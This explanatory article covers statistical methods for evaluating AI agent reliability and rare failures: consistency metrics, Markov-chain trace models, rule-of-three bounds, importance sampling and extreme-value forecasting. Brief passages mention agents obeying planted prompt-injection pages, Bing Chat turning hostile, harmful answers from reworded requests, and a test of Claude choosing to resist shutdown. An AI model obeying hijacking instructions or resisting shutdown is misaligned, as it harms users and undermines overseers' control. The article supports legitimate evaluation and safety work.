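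| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks with violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare, severe violations.

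Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus twice that probability. A score of 1 therefore means that runs never disagree, and a score of 0 means that they disagree half the time, like coin flips.

The first version of this metric mistakenly gave a task zero unless every run had the same result, so four successes in five runs and three successes in five both scored zero. Under the corrected formula, they score 0.36 and 0.04. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton team's public dashboard, explains the error.

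The corrected score still depends on the number of runs, because a few runs may give the same result by chance. If every task succeeds 80% of the time, the true value is 0.36, but the expected score is 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. The team chose to describe the runs it observed. To compare tests with different numbers of runs, an evaluator can remove the bias by using 1 − 4p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1) for each task, where K is the number of runs.

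### The test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it leaves the database in the right final state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

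The protocol specified five runs per task, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set the temperature. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments to imitate real users. For the environment test, the researchers changed details such as date formats and data field names. They also injected faults such as time-outs and server errors into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

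#### Consistency

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the questions with a consistency of 0.60. After correction for the small number of runs, that means two attempts at the same question would have different outcomes at least a quarter of the time.

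High consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is good, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. The least accurate model on GAIA solved 12.9% of questions, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest in the test. The overall reliability score can also hide low accuracy. Two models with accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2% both have a reliability of 0.82, so readers need to see accuracy alongside it.

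All 15 models were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for types and from 0.53 to 0.79 for order. Varying the order does no harm if the answer is right, but it makes an agent harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

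Consistency usually rose or fell steadily with question difficulty, although it had been expected to be lowest on questions of medium difficulty. Some models were most consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

#### Robustness

Rewording instructions hurt performance more than injecting tool faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy under injected faults, while prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rewording caused smaller losses on τ-bench, where the tools allow few valid courses of action. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may run the wrong web search.

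The fault test injects faults into 20% of tool calls, but under the published pseudocode only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. After injecting a fault, the software retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. High scores on this test therefore don't show that an agent would cope with a tool that is down for an hour.

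Capping the robustness ratios at 1 introduces a bias in the other direction. If an agent happens to do better on the reworded tasks, its ratio stays at 1, but if it happens to do worse, the ratio falls. So an agent unaffected by rewording would still score slightly below 1 on average.

#### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One states 70% confidence every time, so it is well calibrated but does not discriminate. The other discriminates well because it states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

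| | Always states 70% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | none | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The other agent is slightly miscalibrated, but a user could find every error by checking the answers marked 30%. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it correctly ranks the second agent higher.

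Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve everywhere. The dashboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show gains in both for OpenAI. For Google's Gemini Flash models on GAIA, the *Provider* page shows better calibration and much worse discrimination. Random confidence ratings would get a discrimination score of 0.5.

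| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Brier score from always stating the average | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

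The bottom row gives a benchmark for the Brier scores, which is the score of 1 − a(1 − a) that an agent would get by stating its own average success rate a after every task. Only GPT-5.5 matches it. For the other three, an owner would have predicted success better by using the agent's average from past tests than by using its stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues also found that on τ-bench, most models' confidence distinguished solved tasks from failed ones no better than chance, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions.

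Small differences in the τ-bench columns mean very little. The published scores appear to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five, since 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If so, all three runs agreed on 21 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 20 for GPT-5.2, so their outcome consistency differs by only one task.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

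Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Better models could eventually make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, because a model that gets everything right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy but call it practically vacuous, because models remain far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making harder benchmarks. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks in every run or on different ones each time.

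Each position is partly right. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so the metric is less independent of accuracy than its designers intended, and evaluators will learn less from it as models improve. The practical difference between consistent and inconsistent systems shrinks more slowly. At 99% accuracy, a system whose errors fall at random has a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row on the same task. If the errors all come from 1% of tasks, the system succeeds all 100 times on each of the others. That difference will matter to a company that runs a task thousands of times a day, even when the consistency scores are nearly equal.

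Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues recommend weighting the metrics for the application or leaving some out.

They acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of agents' work, and the researchers tested only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, on each. A language model judged the safety violations. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher setting. The researchers also do not use the classical definition of reliability, failure-free operation over a stated period, because agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed operational profile. The paper's scores therefore can't be converted into failures per month.

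The scaffold can distort a measure of consistency. Before publishing the final results, the team found and fixed two problems. Agents could reach GAIA's answers in three ways, including through copies of the benchmark online, and a missing software component made every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet fail. A fault like the missing component produces the same result on every run, so it lowers accuracy but makes the agent look more consistent.

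### From traces to a success-time distribution

A pass or fail result captures very little of what happens in a run. In April 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain, a method that uses the whole trace, the record of an agent's steps, to fit an absorbing Markov chain. Such a chain has end states that it cannot leave once it enters them, which for an agent are success and failure.

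The software describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry. It groups similar steps into states, which might correspond to planning, calling a tool or recovering from an error. It then counts how often agents move from one state to another, adding 1 to every count so that a possible move that never occurred in the sample does not get a probability of zero.

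Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between working states, r the column of probabilities of moving from each working state straight to success, and s a row that marks the starting state. The probability of success within d steps is

R(d) = s(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1))r = s(I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. Each term in the sum covers the runs that succeed after exactly that many working steps. As d grows, R(d) approaches R∞, the probability of succeeding eventually.

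With a single working state, the formula needs no matrices. Suppose that on each step an agent has an 8% chance of finishing successfully, a 2% chance of failing for good and a 90% chance of carrying on. Then

R(d) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^d).

The agent succeeds within 10 steps 52% of the time, within 20 steps 70%, and eventually 80%. If independent runs follow this chain, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and pass@8 is over 99.9%. The paper calls R(d), the probability of success within d steps, the reliability decay curve, although as defined it rises with d. All three measures can be calculated from the distribution of the time to success.

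The chain can also predict the effect of a small change. If a backup tool halved the chance of permanent failure to 1% per step and let the agent carry on instead, the chance of eventual success would rise to 0.08/0.09, or 89%. An owner could use such estimates to choose which changes to test fully.

#### How well the chain fits

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two checks of the method's assumptions. The first is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted distribution of success times with the observed one. The second uses the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two.

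The method accepted every fit on 30 sets of simulated traces generated by a first-order chain. On 15 sets generated by a second-order chain, the test of success times never detected the problem, but the comparison of the two models always did. A good match to the observed success times is therefore weak evidence that the chain describes how the agent works.

In the main test, the researchers simulated 400 traces for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a Markov chain to half of them and used it to predict the other half. The predicted probability of success within d steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But the traces came from a true absorbing chain with some noise added, so the test shows that the software can recover a Markov chain when one generated the data, not that real agents behave like one. The researchers have not yet run the same test on real traces from benchmarks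 such as τ-bench.

A Markov chain may fit these traces poorly because an agent's next step can depend on more than its current state. An agent that has called the same broken tool five times is in a different position from one that has called it once, even if the software labels both states "tool call". Old errors also remain in the text that the model reads at every later step. If a chain fails the checks, the researchers recommend dividing the traces into more uniform groups, choosing better features or using a richer model, such as a hidden Markov model.

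The formulas for repeated attempts also assume that every run follows the same chain. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the pooled chain has an R∞ of 0.8 and a predicted pass^8 of 17%, but the true figure is 80%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such hidden differences between tasks always push pass^k above the formula's value and pass@k below it. It recommends using this gap, 63 points in the example, as a warning sign.

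### Success on longer tasks

R(d) describes what happens when an agent gets more steps for the same tasks. Owners also need to know how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

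In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the relationship, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's length. Success then halves with every additional T₅₀, the 50% horizon:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

The 50% horizon, T₅₀, determines the other horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32 × T₅₀, the 90% horizon is 0.15 × T₅₀ and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × T₅₀. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. An agent can thus do impressively well on long tasks and still fail often on one-hour jobs.

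Ord found that the model fitted METR's results on software and research tasks well. A natural explanation is that a long task consists of many small ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. Ord left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

The hazard may not be constant, since agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and an error in one part of a task then need not spoil the rest. In March 2025, METR's first estimates put the 50% horizon of the best AI model of the time at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. The second is a quarter of the first, whereas a constant hazard predicts about a third. This is only weak evidence against a constant hazard, because METR calculated both horizons from a fitted curve with a different shape.

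A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same gap. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on the hard half of the tasks and nine hours on the easy half. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is then 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, again about a quarter as long. The hazard seems to fall with task length because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

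The hazard can also rise during a task. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 invented facts and turned hostile in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. An agent that deteriorates like this will do worse on long tasks than its results on short ones suggest.

These differences matter most when an evaluator extrapolates to longer tasks. A constant hazard with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours predicts 6% success on a ten-hour task, while the mixture of easy and hard tasks predicts 23%. An evaluator might not be able to tell the two models apart using tasks of up to two or three hours, so an owner who plans to assign ten-hour tasks should include some in the evaluation.

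## Estimating rare and severe failures

An agent that passes a test on every run may still do something disastrous once in 10,000 requests. To assess that risk, an evaluator must estimate both how often bad outcomes occur and how bad they are. An average combines the two, and most tests are too small to measure either precisely.

### Frequency and severity

Suppose that assistants D and E process invoices and the owner records the cost of every mistake. D makes a $10 mistake on 10% of invoices, while E makes a $1,000 mistake on 0.1% of them. Both assistants' mistakes cost an average of $1 per invoice.

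| | D: frequent small mistakes | E: rare large mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per invoice | $1 | $1 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected severity | $10 | $1,000 |
| 99% quantile of cost | $10 | $0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $10 | $10 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $10 | $100 |

Expected severity is the average cost of a failure, and multiplying it by the failure rate gives the mean cost per case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Of E's invoices, 0.1% have a $1,000 mistake and the rest have none, so the average loss across the worst 1% is $100 per invoice.

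The 99% quantile makes E look better because all of E's mistakes lie beyond it. A quantile marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes in it are. CVaR does, but it also depends on how large a share of outcomes, counted from the worst, it averages. Over the worst 10% of invoices, D and E have the same CVaR.

For a cost L and a worst share α, the formula is

CVaR = q + (average of max(L − q, 0)) / α,

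where q is the quantile that cuts off the worst share. For E with α = 0.01, q is $0 and the average excess is $1, so CVaR is $100. If the evaluator has a quality score instead of a cost, the tail is at the low end and CVaR averages the lowest scores.

Very few observations determine these figures. In a test of 1,000 invoices, the worst 1% is ten invoices. E would make no mistakes in 37% of such tests, giving an estimated CVaR of zero. It would make one mistake in another 37%, giving an estimate of $100, and two or more in the remaining 26%, giving an estimate of $200 or more.

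Expected severity is even harder to estimate because only the failures provide data on it. If four failures cost $10 each and a fifth costs $5,000, the average cost is $1,008 with the fifth failure and $10 without it.

Owners can set a separate limit for each class of failure instead of combining frequency and severity. Aviation does this, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. For catastrophic failures of civil airliners, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one in a billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. *A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents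 that walk, design chips or fill in web forms, also lists risk across runs separately from the spread of results.

### The rule of three

A test without a single failure still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

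(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A service with a million requests a day could pass that test and still fail up to 100 times a day.

The test is also hard to pass. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 requests is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail less than about once in 585,000 requests. An evaluator can allow for one failure by planning a longer test of about 47,000 trials, because the upper bound on the failure rate after one failure in n trials is about 4.7/n.

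Evidence gathered before a fault is fixed can't be carried over, since the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

### Dependent trials and unrepresentative tests

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator who runs 300 prompts 100 times each has 30,000 results. But if failure depends mainly on the prompt, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and the system could still fail every time on 1% of prompts.

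Failures may also come in bursts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns: X, the probability that a run fails, and Λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If Λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate, bursts start only a tenth as often as isolated failures would, so a test is more likely to miss them. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − Λ)), so with Λ at 0.9, 30,000 clean trials rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000.

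A mismatch between the test and the operational profile can be just as damaging. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 clean trials included an attached file, but 20% of live requests do. The test results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on requests with files. Failures on those requests alone could therefore affect 0.2% of all live requests, 20 times the apparent limit of 0.01%. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

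In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) partly addresses this problem for autonomous vehicles. It gives each driving context its own failure probability and uses information about how the contexts differ, such as weather records and traffic density, to constrain how far apart those probabilities can be. The results depend on how well an assessor can justify those constraints.

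### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

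Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior distribution, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. If the assessor starts in a specific kind of complete ignorance, the chance of t more hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

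Other kinds of evidence, such as a development method's track record, give only limited support for claims that failures are very rare. If a method has produced n successful products and no unsuccessful ones, an assessor with no prior view should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding, which is 92% after ten successes. Ten safe releases are therefore reasonable evidence that the eleventh will be safe, but they don't support a claim of one failure in a billion.

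Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In data from a command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Another strategy is to build several versions of a program and let them vote, but the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than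 others, so programmers who work separately can still get the same ones wrong. Owners of AI systems face this problem when they use one model to check another. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is invalid.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years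 to cover that distance.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate it to within 20%, an evaluator needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before release.

Most AI services don't need to be as reliable as a flight computer, but their scale can make the requirement almost as strict. If an agent performs a million tasks a day and its owner will accept one deleted database a year, the failure rate must be below 1 in 365 million. Demonstrating that directly would take 1.1 billion trials without a failure, which would cost over a billion dollars at $1 a trial.

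These arguments apply when testing is the only source of evidence. Lorenzo Strigini made this point in a message that Derek Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a system safety mailing list. Strigini considered the RAND conclusion correct for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and noted that the calculation also assumes neither the car nor its use changes. Aviation has mostly relied on other evidence for software. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines require a more rigorous development process where failures would be more severe, and deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for machine-learning components as well.

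### Evidence from before the test

Evidence from earlier versions, simulations or similar products can go into the prior distribution, but nobody can justify a complete distribution. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000" but have no basis for dividing that 90% among the lower rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the extra assumptions needed to complete the distribution can strongly affect the conclusion when a test produces few failures or none.

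Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this choice depends on the claim being assessed, so the worst prior for an average failure rate may differ from the worst prior for an upper bound.

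For an upper bound and a clean test, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The worst prior puts all of the favourable belief at ε, the highest rate it allows, and all of the remaining belief just above p, where a clean test is most likely to occur by luck. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

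θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With p at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 100,000, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of clean trials.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

A 50% prior doesn't help, since the rule of three needs only 30,000 trials, while a 95% prior makes the test unnecessary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already relatively high. In the vehicle example, being 90% sure that the cars are ten times safer than required would cut the test distance from 275 million miles to 76 million.

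If the test produces a failure, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the failure rate. Without one, the worst prior would put all of the favourable belief on a rate of exactly zero, which a single failure would refute.

The method shows how much prior evidence contributes to the result, but it can't supply that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that strong prior beliefs about software usually have a scientific basis, and a new type of AI model has less of a track record than a flight computer. Strong prior beliefs are easier to justify for a small update to a model that has already handled millions of requests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that use safe operation before a change to support claims about the system afterward, under stated assumptions such as that the change was an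 improvement.

It also describes confidence bootstrapping, in which an owner releases a system in stages and uses failure-free operation at each stage to justify the next. This is slow without prior evidence. Under the formula from Littlewood and Strigini, for a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage, that stage can be only 1/19 as long as all the failure-free use so far. The owner of an assistant that has handled 30,000 requests without failure could release it for about 1,600 more, or for longer with a stronger prior.

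### Making failures more frequent

In accelerated testing, engineers make failures occur sooner than they would in normal use, then convert the results back to normal conditions. Pan and colleagues list three forms that suit AI systems: sending requests faster, making the inputs harder or corrupting them, and making the environment more hostile, for example by planting traps in what an agent reads.

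Faster use is the easiest form of accelerated testing to interpret. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for their one-in-a-billion requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A controller that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years, and one that receives one input a month would need only 16 days. They thought this was little help for flight computers, which need many inputs a second. The method is much better suited to an assistant that performs one important task a day for each customer, provided the evaluator can run and grade the tasks quickly.

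To estimate how often an agent will fail in deployment, multiply its failure rate on planted traps by the frequency of real ones. Suppose an agent browses the web and 1 page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions meant to hijack it. If the agent obeys the instructions on 20 of 1,000 planted trap pages, its failure rate is 2% on such pages and 2 in a million on all pages. Finding 20 failures by ordinary browsing would take about 10 million pages. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimated trap frequency and on how closely the planted traps resemble real ones.

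No such conversion exists for many other stresses. A mechanical engineer can overload a part and use known physics to predict how long it will last under a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally has no comparable measure of stress, because unusual combinations of events cause its failures. If an assistant fails on 5% of prompts filled with typing errors, we cannot calculate its failure rate on ordinary prompts from that figure alone.

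Importance sampling makes the conversion exact, at least in principle. The evaluator draws outputs from a second source that produces failures more often, then gives each output a weight equal to its probability under the real system divided by its probability under the second source. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a less safe version of the same language model as the second source. For k sampled answers x₁ to x_k, their estimate of the probability of a harmful answer is

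(1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where P is the probability under the real model, Q is the probability under the altered one, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.2 under the altered one. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of its value. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. In practice, the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise.

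Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, depending on the model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates of the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

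Some of those rare failures may be errors by the AI model that graded the answers. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers and checked 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that produced only harmless answers. The researchers acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Their method also requires access to the tested model's parameters, and they tried it only on single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning first.

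Rewording a request without changing its meaning often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The researchers tested this by having another model rewrite each request in 25 ways. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

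Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. If half of the real model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model rarely gives, a sample of 500 will probably contain none of them. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and the evaluator will not be able to tell from the sample that it is too low.

Other methods don't need a second model. A probability of one in a million may be the product of three steps with a probability of 1% each, and an evaluator can measure each step with a few thousand samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach, with each step defined as a higher level of a risk score. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but periodically shift effort to the unfinished answers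 that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They found this more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

Evaluators can also search over inputs instead of outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's activations. Importance sampling was more accurate on the small models tested, and both methods were better than plain random sampling.

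### Forecasting from near misses

Provoking severe failures on purpose can be dangerous, even in a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this as a reason to extrapolate from near misses instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) introduced a way to do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

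The method first measures how likely each test query is to cause a failure. A query that produces a harmless answer once may have a 3% chance of producing a harmful one on the next attempt. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, p. They calculate it directly from the model's probabilities for a particular harmful output, or estimate it by sampling many answers. The forecast then takes four steps.

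1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and near 1.
2. Rank the scores and estimate what share of queries, S, would exceed each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 exceeds the highest score and about 1 in 100 exceeds the tenth highest.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

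The straight line comes from a theorem about maxima. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the share of values above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

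| Share of queries with a higher score | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

No query in the test had much more than a 7% chance of causing a failure, but the owner should expect the worst of 100,000 live queries to have about a 37% chance. The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen level of risk. Estimating the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment can also help, since it may be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

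#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for Anthropic's Claude models, then compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

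| | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of queries above a risk threshold, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An owner can therefore use a forecast as a warning, but a low forecast doesn't prove that the system is safe.

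The method did better in a test of whether Claude would answer multiple-choice questions by choosing options such as resisting shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline in the more useful cases, where no test query had a probability above 50%.

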